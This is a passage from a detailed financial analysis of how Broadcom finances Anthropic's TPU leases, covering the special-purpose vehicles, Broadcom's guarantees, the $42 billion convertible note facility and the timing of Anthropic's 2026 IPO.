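Lenders thus accepted more than three times as much unsupported debt in the October vehicle, and probably wanted higher interest in return. Banks reportedly hesitated over the deal, and Broadcom reportedly accepted higher rates to complete it, but the lenders' announcement doesn't give the rates. The hesitation is plausible because the final amount is well below the $100 billion under discussion in August, although the deal could also be smaller because the other companies were removed from it.

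Higher interest rates could cost Anthropic as well as the SPV, because the SPV's main source of income is Anthropic's rent. If the lease passed on the whole increase, a rate of 9% instead of 8% would raise the rent by about $66 million a year on the hypothetical $10 billion loan, and by about $420 million a year on $63 billion. Broadcom could absorb some of the cost by charging less for the hardware.

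Tan took a more favourable view of the negotiations, saying in the announcement that the deal "validates that there is capital available" to finance the growth of AI computing. Lenders did provide the capital for this deal, but with a guarantee on more than two-thirds of it.

### What Broadcom has promised on the $63 billion

In the October deal, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley limit Broadcom's residual value support to an amount equal to the first lien, about $43.5 billion. Some accounts wrongly say Broadcom covers losses on all $63 billion.

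Suppose Anthropic defaults while the SPV owes the full $63 billion, and the racks sell for $25 billion. The first-lien lenders receive all the proceeds and are still owed $18.5 billion, which Broadcom pays. The second-lien lenders lose their entire $19.5 billion. If Broadcom had guaranteed all the debt, it would have to pay $38 billion.

This example assumes that Broadcom's support benefits the first-lien lenders, as KSL reported. The announcement instead describes support "to the SPV", which could in theory use the money to repay other lenders too. Under either reading, Broadcom's payment could not exceed about $43.5 billion.

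The lenders also described the October promise differently, as support for the hardware's residual value. In June, Broadcom backed Anthropic's lease payments, so its exposure should end once Anthropic has made them all. Under the October promise, if the rent has not repaid the whole first lien by the end of the lease, Broadcom might have to pay even though Anthropic never missed a payment. Whether this could happen depends on the repayment schedule, which the lenders have not announced.

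Broadcom considered the promise important enough to report to the markets regulator. It filed a notice under Item 2.03 on 27 October, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Companies use this item to disclose new debts and obligations under arrangements they keep off their balance sheets. AiSeek cautions that the choice of item alone does not establish the terms.

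The June and October promises total at most $72.5 billion, more than Broadcom's own debt in May. Broadcom is unlikely to face both maximums at once, because Anthropic should be paying down the June leases while the October hardware is still arriving. According to KSL, the credit rating agency Moody's considered Broadcom among the strongest large technology companies but thought that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

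### The AI XPV platform and its 20-gigawatt aim

Broadcom plans to do many more of these deals through its 20-gigawatt financing platform, the AI XPV Platform. Tan explained on Broadcom's June earnings call that he wanted to bring together Broadcom's technology and partners with "the strongest balance sheets" to supply the leading AI companies, according to the news site Communications Today.

The platform is a plan for a series of financings, and investors have not agreed to fund the full 20 gigawatts. Broadcom called Apollo and Blackstone "initial anchor investors", but announced only the $35 billion for Anthropic. The October announcement does not name the platform. The October vehicle serves the same purpose, so it is reasonable to count it towards the platform's aim, though its lead lenders are mostly different.

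Even with both vehicles, most of the money has yet to be raised. At the June vehicle's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion, and the $98 billion raised so far would cover 14% of that. At the bottom of Tan's price range, $20 billion per gigawatt, the total would be $400 billion, and the money raised would cover about a quarter. Some AI companies may pay for hardware in other ways, which would reduce the amount the platform needs to raise.

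Broadcom would struggle to support all of that debt on the terms it has given so far. Its promises cover about 74% of the debt in the two vehicles, and the same share of $400 billion to $700 billion would be roughly $300 billion to $520 billion. Broadcom would never owe the full sum at once, because rent payments would reduce the early guarantees before the later ones began. But its free cash flow in the August quarter was only about $55 billion at an annual rate. Broadcom will probably need lenders to accept less support in future deals, and the share it covers has already fallen from 83% in June to 69% in October.

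### Are the vehicles part of the $125.2 billion lease commitment?

The $125.2 billion probably includes the October vehicle, but it is unclear from the filings whether it includes the June one. Neither vehicle's announcement mentions that figure, and Broadcom's note on the June deal gives the size of its guarantee but not the total rent.

The order of events is the best evidence on whether the October SPV's $63 billion adds to Anthropic's commitments. The $125.2 billion figure was already public on 1 October, more than three weeks before the lenders announced the deal. The lenders described the deal as part of a compute agreement that Broadcom had announced earlier, most likely the April 2026 agreement, which Broadcom disclosed in a regulatory filing and which also starts in 2027. In June, investors took over existing leases. If the October SPV did the same, Anthropic will pay a new owner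 under leases it had already counted, and the $63 billion adds nothing to its commitments.

The size of the $125.2 billion commitment gives some reason to think it excludes the June vehicle. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement would cost $122.5 billion, which is close to the full commitment. If so, the commitment covers capacity that starts in 2027, but not the racks that began to arrive in mid-2026. But the June leases and the commitment both run for five years, and Anthropic could have included every TPU lease in one figure.

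| | Only the October vehicle is included | Both vehicles are included |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware financed so far | $63 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of the $125.2 billion | 50% | 78% |
| Still to finance | About $62 billion | About $27 billion |

These shares are approximate because debt and rent are different amounts. Rent has to cover the SPV's interest as well as the price of the racks. At the invented rate of 8%, five years of rent on $98 billion of hardware would come to about $123 billion, close to the $125.2 billion commitment. The match looks like a coincidence rather than a sign that the commitment is simply the rent on the two vehicles, because Forlini reported that the $125.2 billion excludes interest.

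Some of the remaining hardware may not need an SPV. The note facility applies to lease fees that Anthropic owes to Broadcom itself, so Broadcom may plan to remain the lessor for part of the capacity. Alternatively, it may be the lessor only until it finds investors to take over the leases, as it did in June.

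## How does the $42 billion loan work?

The note facility lets Anthropic pay Broadcom's quarterly chip rent with convertible notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion. The debt then grows until Anthropic repays it or it converts into Anthropic shares. The facility covers only rent that Anthropic owes to Broadcom itself, and Anthropic may lose access to much of the facility after a default.

### The terms

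The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, six days before Anthropic announced its TPU deal with Google and Broadcom. The companies probably negotiated the two together.

Early reports gave no interest rate, maturity or conversion price. The contract, an exhibit to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), includes the interest rate, but Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out several conversion prices in its commercial agreements. SEC rules let companies do this for terms they keep confidential and consider immaterial.

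| Term | What is known |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Anthropic |
| Buyer | Broadcom, which may designate a financing partner |
| Limit | $42 billion |
| Permitted use | Quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease |
| Cash for Anthropic | None |
| Interest | 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period" |
| How interest is paid | Added to the debt each quarter |
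| Conversion | Into Anthropic shares |
| Restricted account | Anthropic paid in cash in April 2026 and may have to add more |
| After certain defaults | Much of the lease debt may fall due at once, with limited use of the notes to pay it |

Broadcom has disclosed much less. Its report for the quarter ended 3 May 2026 covers the date the agreement took effect, but Broadcom did not include the notes in its list of commitments or its account of later events. It did describe its $29 billion guarantee for the June vehicle, which it signed five weeks after the quarter ended. This may be because the guarantee could force Broadcom to pay out cash, while the notes only delay cash coming in. Broadcom did warn investors in general terms that its "exposure to credit or customer default risks" may increase.

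### How rent turns into debt

An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes the fee, but the parent company issues the note. Paying with a note therefore means that Anthropic itself owes the debt directly, and Broadcom may later receive Anthropic shares.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fee is $2 billion a quarter and Anthropic pays with notes for a year. Interest at 9% a year is 2.25% a quarter.

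| Quarter | Interest added | New note | Total debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | $2 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Second | $45 million | $2 billion | $4.05 billion |
| Third | $91 million | $2 billion | $6.14 billion |
| Fourth | $138 million | $2 billion | $8.27 billion |

Anthropic has used the chips for a year without paying cash, and owes $8.27 billion for $8 billion of rent. Even if it pays the next fees in cash, the existing debt grows by about 9.3% a year, because interest is added to the debt every quarter. Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

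The 13% rate applies to notes that Anthropic issues during a Breach Period. This separate rate suggests that Broadcom has agreed to accept at least some notes while Anthropic is in breach. Notes that Anthropic issued earlier, in normal conditions, would apparently stay at 9%.

Both rates are well above what Broadcom pays to borrow. The bonds it issued in July 2025 pay between 4.6% and 5.2%. If Broadcom borrowed at 5% to replace the missing rent, it would earn a margin of four percentage points, or about $1.7 billion a year on $42 billion of notes. In return, it would take the risk that Anthropic never pays. It would also have to pay its own bondholders in cash while recording income from Anthropic that it had not yet received.

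Nine per cent is also high for a convertible note. Lenders usually accept less interest on convertible debt because they value the chance to own shares. Anthropic can avoid the cost by paying its rent in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's money on hand before the share sale at $131 billion. Unless that money earns more than 9%, using it is cheaper than issuing notes.

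### How much could Anthropic draw?

Anthropic had issued no notes by 2 August 2026 and expected to issue none before its IPO in November. It is unlikely to issue any in the first weeks after the IPO, because the capacity in the April agreement starts in 2027 and most of the rent should start then too. Broadcom's results on 9 December cover a quarter that ended before the IPO, so the first useful figures will probably come in 2027.

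Spread evenly over five years, the $125.2 billion lease commitment comes to $6.3 billion a quarter, so the notes could replace six to seven quarters of rent. Broadcom would go without that cash in the meantime. Each quarterly payment equals nearly half the free cash flow Broadcom reported for the quarter to 2 August.

Anthropic may not be able to use the notes for all of this rent, because it will owe part of the money to the SPV that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley are financing. If the commitment includes only the October vehicle, the notes could cover roughly two-thirds of the remaining $62 billion. If it also includes the June vehicle, about $27 billion remains, which is too little for Anthropic to use the full $42 billion on the current commitment.

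Each time Broadcom passes a lease to outside investors, the amount of rent that Anthropic can pay in notes probably falls. New leases would raise that amount if the agreement covers them, and Broadcom expects to supply far more chips than the current commitment seems to include.

Broadcom could ease its own cash shortage by using its right to designate a financing partner. In the simplest arrangement, the partner would pay Broadcom the amount of the fee immediately, take the note, and wait for Anthropic to repay it. Broadcom would also shed the risk, unless the partner demanded a guarantee, as lenders did in both vehicles. KSL did not name a partner.

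### The restricted account

In April 2026, within a month of the agreement taking effect, Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Anthropic still owns the cash but can't spend it freely. The account probably works much like a tenant's deposit, which a landlord can use if the tenant stops paying.

Anthropic therefore set aside money for Broadcom before it had borrowed anything. It may have to add more "in certain circumstances", according to KSL, which did not list them or give the size of the first deposit. Agreements of this type often require a larger deposit when the borrower's finances weaken, it misses a payment, or the amount it owes grows. If Anthropic's agreement works this way, Broadcom could ask for more cash when Anthropic has little to spare.

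A deposit also raises the effective cost of the notes. Suppose Anthropic had to keep $1 billion in the account for every $10 billion of notes. It would postpone $10 billion of rent but have only $9 billion more to spend, because $1 billion would be locked up. At 9%, a year's interest on the notes would be about $900 million, or 10% of the $9 billion. Any interest earned on the account would lower the effective cost slightly.

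A deposit of that size gives Broadcom only limited protection. If Anthropic defaulted with $10 billion of notes outstanding, the deposit would repay a tenth of the debt. Broadcom would have to recover the rest from Anthropic as an unsecured lender, unless the agreement gives it a claim on other assets.

### What conversion would give Broadcom

If the $42 billion of notes converted at the IPO price of $83, Broadcom would receive about 506 million shares. The actual conversion price may be very different. If Anthropic had 18 billion shares before conversion, a round number close to the count implied by its market value after the listing, Broadcom would then own 2.7% of the company.

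The percentage depends on when and how the companies set the price. They signed the agreement when Anthropic was still private, a few weeks after investors valued it at $380 billion. If they fixed a price based on that valuation, Broadcom would get about four times as many shares as at the IPO price. The table is based on 18 billion existing shares and excludes interest.

| Hypothetical conversion price | Basis | New shares | Broadcom's stake |
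|---|---|---|---|
| $21 | Valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 | 2 billion | 10% |
| $54 | Valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 | 778 million | 4.1% |
| $70 | Bottom of the price range that Anthropic proposed in November | 600 million | 3.2% |
| $78 | Top of that range | 538 million | 2.9% |
| $83 | IPO price | 506 million | 2.7% |
| $166 | Twice the IPO price | 253 million | 1.4% |

The first two prices are approximate because Anthropic had fewer shares at the time. There is no evidence that the companies chose the February valuation, and a company about to raise money at a higher price would have good reason to resist it. But the price isn't known yet, so it isn't safe to assume that the stake is under 3%.

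Companies can also let the conversion price follow the market. Broadcom would then get shares worth $42 billion on the day of conversion. A fixed price sets the number of shares in advance, so their total value depends on the share price. If the fixed price were $83 and the shares rose to $100, Broadcom's 506 million shares would be worth $50.6 billion, a gain of $8.6 billion. If the shares fell to $50, they would be worth $25.3 billion. Broadcom would then do better to keep the notes and wait for repayment, if it had that choice and Anthropic could still pay.

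Interest could increase Broadcom's stake if it converts along with the original debt. At 9%, $42 billion of notes left for five years would grow to about $65.5 billion. At $83 a share, that would convert into 790 million shares, or 4.2% of Anthropic. But Anthropic would issue the notes gradually, so most of them would have less time to accrue interest.

Even a 10% stake would not give Broadcom much control. Anthropic's founders own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic also has non-voting Class N shares, which it says are held primarily by "strategic business partners", a description that would fit Broadcom. If Broadcom received Class N shares and sold them to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become ordinary voting shares.

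Convertible notes can also distort the borrower's reported profit. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion at Anthropic to the rising value of its shares, which forced it to record a higher value for notes it had already issued to other investors. It had not yet issued any to Broadcom. The loss did not use up cash, and Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic accounts for Broadcom's notes in the same way, it could report another large loss if its shares rise in value.

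### What happens after a default

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately and also limit its use of the $42 billion facility to pay them. A performance default is a failure to keep a promise other than payment. In many leases, those promises include insuring the equipment and providing financial accounts on time.

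A default can make future payments due at once, which lawyers call acceleration. In the invented example, suppose the $2 billion quarterly fee is part of a five-year lease. Anthropic pays with notes for the first year, which leaves $32 billion of rent. It then misses a payment, and three-quarters of the remaining rent falls due. Anthropic now owes $24 billion that quarter instead of the $2 billion it expected.

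Anthropic has used $8 billion of the $42 billion facility, leaving $34 billion, which is enough to cover the $24 billion lump sum. But it may not be able to draw that much after the default. One likely obstacle is that the notes are for quarterly fees, and the lump sum may not count as one. The 13% rate suggests that Anthropic could still use notes for some ordinary fees during a breach, which fits the warning that its access would be limited rather than cut off.

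Anthropic might also have to repay its existing notes early. Debt contracts commonly let a lender demand early repayment if the borrower defaults on a related agreement. If this one does, Broadcom could demand about $8.3 billion for the first year's notes, bringing the total to more than $32 billion.

Lenders do not usually have to keep lending to a borrower in default, so the restriction is normal. It matters more here because the facility exists only to pay this rent. Anthropic's lender is also its landlord, and one default can affect both agreements. A company with a separate bank loan might still be able to draw on it after a dispute with its landlord.

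If Anthropic expects to run short of cash, it can issue a note when the fee falls due and avoid missing the payment. The facility can carry it through a few weak quarters this way, but helps much less if Anthropic has already missed a payment or has broken another term of the lease that a note can't fix.

Broadcom might also choose not to demand the money. Anthropic is due to become its largest XPU customer, and pushing it into insolvency would put both future orders and repayment of the notes at risk. Broadcom could waive the default, give Anthropic more time or agree new terms. But if demand for TPUs were still strong, it could try to take back the equipment and lease it to someone else. Anthropic can't count on leniency, particularly if Broadcom has transferred the notes to a financing partner that has no chip sales to protect.

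### The conflict of interest

Anthropic warned that "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's double role might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom did not comment to Reuters. Broadcom has at least six interests in how Anthropic does, including those through the two chip-leasing vehicles and its other customers.

| Broadcom's role | What it would want |
|---|---|
| Supplier to Anthropic | High prices and steady orders |
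| Lessor | Rent on time, and the equipment back after a default |
| Lender | Full repayment with interest |
| Possible shareholder | A higher Anthropic share price |
| Guarantor of debt in the vehicles | Anthropic to keep paying rent to the SPVs |
| Supplier to Google and OpenAI | Freedom to sell scarce chips to Anthropic's competitors |

The clearest conflict is over price. A customer that can postpone payment may accept a higher price than one that must pay cash immediately, and Broadcom would earn interest on the increase. If Broadcom raised the $2 billion fee in the example by 10%, Anthropic would owe an extra $200 million for the quarter. If Anthropic paid that amount with a note at 9% interest and left it for five years, it would owe $312 million. Fixed prices in the lease would prevent this for equipment that Anthropic has already agreed to take, but not for later orders.

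Anthropic's dependence on the notes could also weaken its position in a dispute. If Broadcom delivered chips late or below the agreed standard, a tenant would normally consider withholding rent. But here a missed payment could accelerate the lease and restrict the notes, so Anthropic might have to pay the rent before disputing the delivery.

As a lender and guarantor, Broadcom has reason to deliver on time and to be patient about rent, which helps Anthropic. If Anthropic is short of cash, it can pay Broadcom with notes and save its cash for the SPVs, which have to repay their own lenders. Broadcom would wait for its rent, but the June and October SPVs would be less likely to call on its guarantees.

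This arrangement is good for the vehicles' lenders and less good for Broadcom's shareholders. Broadcom could keep reporting income from Anthropic while receiving notes, and its profit might look healthy for some time before a lack of cash became obvious. Investors can check for this by comparing Broadcom's reported revenue with the cash it collects and by looking for growth in the notes it holds.

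Anthropic's best protection against the conflict is its ability to pay in cash. As long as it can, it does not need to ask Broadcom to postpone anything and can bargain over new chips like any other large customer. The conflict would become much more serious if Anthropic needed the notes to pay its rent and could not quickly switch to another supplier's chips.

### Is it really a loan?

The agreement as it stands is more accurately called a standby facility than a loan, because it is a promise to provide credit later, which the borrower may never use. Anthropic therefore does not owe Broadcom $42 billion. Broadcom has a similar arrangement with its own banks, a $7.5 billion revolving credit facility, and had borrowed nothing from it as of 3 May 2026.

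Broadcom's arrangement is more like buying on credit from a shop than borrowing from a bank, because Anthropic could generally spend a bank's cash on salaries, electricity or another supplier's chips. Unlike a typical shop, Broadcom may end up owning part of Anthropic.

Once Anthropic issues a note, however, "loan" is a fair description. Anthropic will owe a fixed sum with interest, and Broadcom will bear the risk that Anthropic doesn't repay it. No cash changes hands, but that makes little economic difference. If Broadcom lent Anthropic $2 billion in cash and Anthropic used it to pay the rent the same day, both companies would end up in the same position as if Anthropic had issued a $2 billion note.

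Drawing on the facility does not initially increase what Anthropic owes, because the note replaces rent it already had to pay. If Anthropic could use the full $42 billion against the $125.2 billion lease commitment, it would owe $83.2 billion in cash rent and $42 billion in notes. Its total obligations would rise only as interest built up on the notes.

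## Why did Anthropic arrange a supplier loan before its share sale?

Anthropic probably arranged the Broadcom loan as part of its chip order, so that it could cover the rent even if selling shares became difficult. The loan agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, more than five months before the first report of a delay to Anthropic's IPO. The delay, which lasted several weeks, is therefore unlikely to have made the company turn to its supplier for debt instead of equity, as a common account holds. Anthropic sold $65 billion of shares in May and most of an $81 billion offering in November, and it expected to leave the loan unused until the IPO was over.

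### How far the IPO slipped

Anthropic did not give a listing date when it started the process, so the only way to measure a delay is against the dates investors and reporters expected. When it submitted its confidential draft on 1 June, it said it had not yet set the price or number of shares, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. Yellow's *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* cited several outlets that expected an October listing.

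The first delay to the share sale became public on 5 September. Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026), a Reuters report, cited people who had expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus as early as the following week. They now expected it in late September, with a listing just before the US midterm elections on 3 November. Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported a second delay, to November. IT之家's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026) relayed that report in Chinese. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Eyes November IPO, Could Begin Marketing As Early As Nov 9* then gave a timetable that Anthropic kept to.

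| Date of report | Marketing to investors | Listing | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | – | October | – |
| 5 September | Mid-October at the earliest | Days before 3 November | Anthropic wanted to settle a bank credit line first |
| 19 September | – | November | Advisers wanted time to show third-quarter results |
| Early October | Week of 9 November | Mid-November at the earliest | – |
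| Actual dates | 10 November | 19 November | – |

The delay was between three and seven weeks, measured from the October window. Reuters noted in September that companies often adjust their IPO schedules.

The credit line was a $15 billion revolving facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. Anthropic was due to meet analysts, including some from the lending banks, after it had settled the facility, and companies usually wait a few weeks after those meetings before publishing a prospectus. 李's *报道：Anthropic将推迟至10月中旬上市，“史上最大IPO”还得再等等* also linked the new timetable to the credit line. Large banks had been competing to lend to Anthropic, hoping to win work on the IPO, and had committed $10 billion by 19 August.

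The reason for the move to November has better support. According to IT之家, some advisers thought third-quarter figures would help prove Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic left those figures out of the prospectus it published in October and added them before it began marketing the shares, as Parekh notes. This is consistent with Anthropic having waited for them. The Journal's sources also said Anthropic chose November before a former researcher's public warning started a debate about the pace of AI development, so the debate does not explain the date. All of these reasons come from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment on the September report.

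Anthropic did not delay its share sale a third time, although that had looked possible. On 23 October, MarketWatch's *Will Anthropic pull off a November IPO?* (2026) quoted a portfolio manager who thought Anthropic could reasonably stay private and wait for a better opportunity. The midterms then set off the sharpest fall in technology shares in a year. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) cited four people familiar with investors' discussions, who said investors doubted the November date and wanted a lower valuation. Anthropic began its roadshow, the round of meetings at which a company markets its shares, exactly 15 days after publishing its prospectus, the shortest gap US rules allow.

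The delay may have cost Anthropic money by moving the listing from just before the midterms to just after them. In September, investors expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. By 10 November, the top of the proposed price range valued the company at $1.4 trillion, counting shares that employees could still receive (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). At roughly 18 billion shares, a $2 trillion valuation would have meant about $111 a share, compared with the final price of $83. Selling the same number of shares at $111 would have raised about $27 billion more. But nobody had offered to buy at that valuation, so this is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

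### Why the delay does not explain the loan

The loan agreement took effect two months before Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, so it was probably not a replacement for the IPO. Anthropic had already paid cash into the restricted account for Broadcom in April, when there was no listing date.

The public learned of these events in a different order. Reports of the IPO delay appeared on 5 and 19 September, and Reuters revealed the Broadcom loan on 1 October. The bank credit line may have added to the confusion over whether the delay led to the loan. It was also borrowing with a reported link to the delay, but the lenders were banks, and the wait for the credit line pushed back the IPO.

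The loan also doesn't look like a way to get through the extra weeks, since Anthropic did not plan to use it before the IPO and most of the rent that the notes could cover is not due until 2027. Broadcom's search for more than $60 billion of chip debt, which became the October vehicle, doesn't fit this explanation either, because Dina reported those talks on 21 August, two weeks before the first reported delay.

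### What Anthropic raised from shares in 2026

Anthropic sold far more stock in 2026 than it could ever borrow from Broadcom under the note facility.

| Date | Sale | Amount | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Private round | $30 billion | Valuation of $380 billion |
| May | Private round | $65 billion | Valuation of $965 billion |
| November | IPO | About $81 billion | $83 a share |
| November | Private placement with seven companies | $26 billion, as planned | The IPO price |

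The IPO grew late in the process. According to Parekh, a version of the filing that reached banks on 9 November offered about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, for up to $69.3 billion. Anthropic said within hours that the pricing details were inaccurate. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, for up to $64.4 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the final base offering was 980 million shares at $83, worth about 26% more than the announced maximum. This suggests that investors' doubts faded once they saw a price.

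Some of the $81 billion went to existing shareholders, who planned to sell about 24 million of the shares. If they sold that many, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares for $79 billion before fees. Including the two private rounds, it raised about $174 billion from shares in 2026, four times the limit of the Broadcom loan.

The private placement would bring the total to about $200 billion. Parekh names AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as the seven buyers, all of which supply Anthropic with computing or make parts for its suppliers. They agreed to buy non-voting stock at the IPO price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) describes the placement as separate from the IPO and conditional. In March Broadcom agreed to lend to Anthropic, and in November it agreed to buy Anthropic shares, so debt did not replace equity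 even between these two companies.

A narrower version of the claim is still reasonable. When Anthropic pays a quarter's rent with a note, it needs that much less money from shareholders, at least for a time. When it agreed to the loan in March, its shares had last been priced in February, at a valuation of $380 billion. The loan let Anthropic cover future rent without selling more shares at about that price. But the notes can turn into shares, so Anthropic may only have postponed the sale.

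### Selling $42 billion of shares instead

The table compares two hypothetical cases in which Anthropic raises the full $42 billion by selling more shares, one at the May valuation and one at the IPO price. It assumes 18 billion existing shares in both cases and ignores fees. The May share price is approximate because Anthropic had fewer shares then.

| | May valuation | IPO price |
|---|---|---|
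| Price per share | About $54 | $83 |
| New shares | 778 million | 506 million |
| Buyers' stake afterwards | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| What is left of an existing 1% stake | 0.96% | 0.97% |
| Value of the new shares at $83 | $64.6 billion | $42 billion |

A share sale in May would have required 272 million more shares than one in November. At the IPO price, those extra shares were worth $22.6 billion, which existing shareholders would in effect have given to the new buyers. At 9%, interest on $42 billion of notes over the same six months would have been about $1.9 billion.

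The February valuation is more relevant to Anthropic's March decision. At about $21 a share, Anthropic would have had to issue 2 billion shares, worth $166 billion at the IPO price.

The loan looks like a bargain on these figures only because the share price rose. If the price had halved after May, the buyers would have paid $42 billion for shares worth $21 billion, and existing shareholders would have benefited from the sale. Anthropic could not know in March whether the price would rise or fall. Broadcom may also have a right to convert its notes into shares at a low price, in which case much of the saving would go to Broadcom.

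### Six ways to pay for computing

Anthropic had several other sources of money in 2026 and used or negotiated most of them. The comparison below combines reported terms with general features of each type of finance.

| Source | Cost | Dilution | Speed | Collateral | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private share sale | No interest, but new investors share all future gains | About 8% in February and 7% in May | Usually weeks or months | None | Large investors can attach conditions |
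| IPO | Bank fees, at a price that depends on the market that week | About 5% | 24 weeks from draft to listing | None | Public reporting every quarter; the founders keep most votes |
| Bank loans or bonds | Interest in cash | None | Weeks for a bank line | Depends on the borrower's credit | Lenders usually set financial conditions |
| Cloud contract | The provider's own costs and profit, included in the price | None directly | Fast if the provider has spare hardware | Usually none | Ties Anthropic to the provider's chips and sites |
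| Lease from an SPV | Rent that covers the lenders' interest | None | Months to arrange, then delivery in stages | The chips, plus Broadcom's support | Anthropic can lose the chips after a default |
| Convertible notes to Broadcom | 9% interest, added to the debt | 2.7% if all $42 billion converted at $83; the actual terms are not public | Available when rent falls due | Cash in a restricted account | Broadcom is both landlord and lender |

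Selling shares is the safest way for a company with uncertain income to raise money, because shareholders cannot demand repayment. But it is an expensive way to buy chips if the company does well, because an AI chip may be out of date in five or six years, while the investor whose money paid for it still owns part of the company. This is a good reason to lease hardware or borrow to buy it, since Anthropic can finish paying while the chips are still useful. However, it has to pay rent and interest even in a bad year.

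Private investors can also ask for conditions on their funding. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so that money is least certain when Anthropic's sales disappoint. Similarly, up to $20 billion of the $25 billion that Amazon promised in April depends on milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon had already invested $8 billion, and Rijo reports a 12% cap on its stake, which limits how much more stock it can buy.

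Banks were willing to lend, but their $15 billion credit line was only about a third the size of the Broadcom facility. They were also competing for fees from the IPO, a motive that would not have lasted. A large bond sale would have tested whether investors trusted Anthropic's own credit. Lenders to the two chip-leasing vehicles wanted Broadcom to support about three-quarters of the debt, so they would probably have charged Anthropic much more for a similar sum without any support.

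Broadcom has already agreed to take the notes, so Anthropic doesn't have to find a buyer for them when markets are bad. No other source in the table offers tens of billions of dollars with that kind of commitment. In exchange, Anthropic accepts a high interest rate and can use the credit only for Broadcom's rent.

### Anthropic's likely reasons

Anthropic has said little about why it wanted the loan. It did not mention the loan when it announced the chip agreement in April, and it declined to comment when Reuters reported the terms. Any account of its motives is therefore an inference from the dates and the contract.

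The best clue is that the loan took effect days before Anthropic announced a commitment to several gigawatts of TPUs. A promise of credit for part of the rent on those chips would have made the commitment easier to accept. The loan also suited Broadcom, which needed a customer that could pay.

Anthropic had much less cash in March than in the autumn. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Subtracting the $65 billion from May leaves about $66 billion, which is only a rough guide to the March figure because other money came in and went out. On that estimate, a $42 billion facility would have increased the money available to Anthropic by nearly two-thirds.

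Anthropic also had reason to expect a higher share price later. According to AllMind, investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Executives who thought the rise would continue would want to sell as few shares as possible in the spring of 2026. But Anthropic sold $65 billion of shares only two months after agreeing to the loan, so it can't have been very reluctant to sell at the right price.

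The loan also protected Anthropic against a failed IPO, because it could still have paid up to $42 billion of rent with notes if it had called off the sale. This risk became much clearer in early November, when investors questioned whether the roadshow would start at all. It is unclear how much this protection mattered to Anthropic in March, but the company had probably begun to think about an IPO by then, since companies normally prepare for many months before they submit a draft prospectus.

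Keeping control is a less convincing motive for the loan. Some founders avoid selling shares because each sale reduces their votes, but Anthropic's founders keep a majority on most matters through their special share, and the November placement was for non-voting stock.

### Broadcom's reasons and the example of Nvidia

Broadcom's finance chief has said the company helps finance its customers to bridge the gap between the cash that AI labs generate and the costs they have to pay upfront. A lab must commit to chips long before it can sell what they produce. If Broadcom waits for some of its money, or helps the lab find lenders, the lab can order more chips and order them earlier. This explanation was about Broadcom's financing for AI labs in general, and Broadcom did not comment to Reuters on the $42 billion loan.

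Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, put more emphasis on competition. In a Reuters report that KSL carried, he described Broadcom as "having to follow suit" after Nvidia. On this view, a chip company will lose orders if it doesn't offer financing and a competitor does.

According to AllMind, Nvidia committed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Part of the investment arrived in the February round. Four months after the Nvidia deal, Broadcom agreed to its own financing. The timing fits Goldberg's explanation but does not prove that Broadcom was responding to the Nvidia deal.

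Supplier money is large in relation to what Anthropic has promised to buy.

| Supplier | Financing for Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment | Financing as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $15 billion of shares | $30 billion | Up to 50% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of notes | $125.2 billion | Up to 34% |
| Amazon | Up to $25 billion of shares | More than $100 billion | Up to 25% |

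By this measure, Broadcom is less generous than Microsoft and Nvidia, although it offers the largest sum. When Nvidia buys shares, Anthropic can spend the cash on anything, including Broadcom's chips. Broadcom's notes can only pay for Broadcom's equipment, so all the credit supports its own sales. Broadcom also takes a different risk. Nvidia can lose no more than it invested, while Broadcom could lose the unpaid notes and also have to pay out on its guarantees for the two vehicles. The table leaves out those guarantees, which would make Broadcom's total support much larger.

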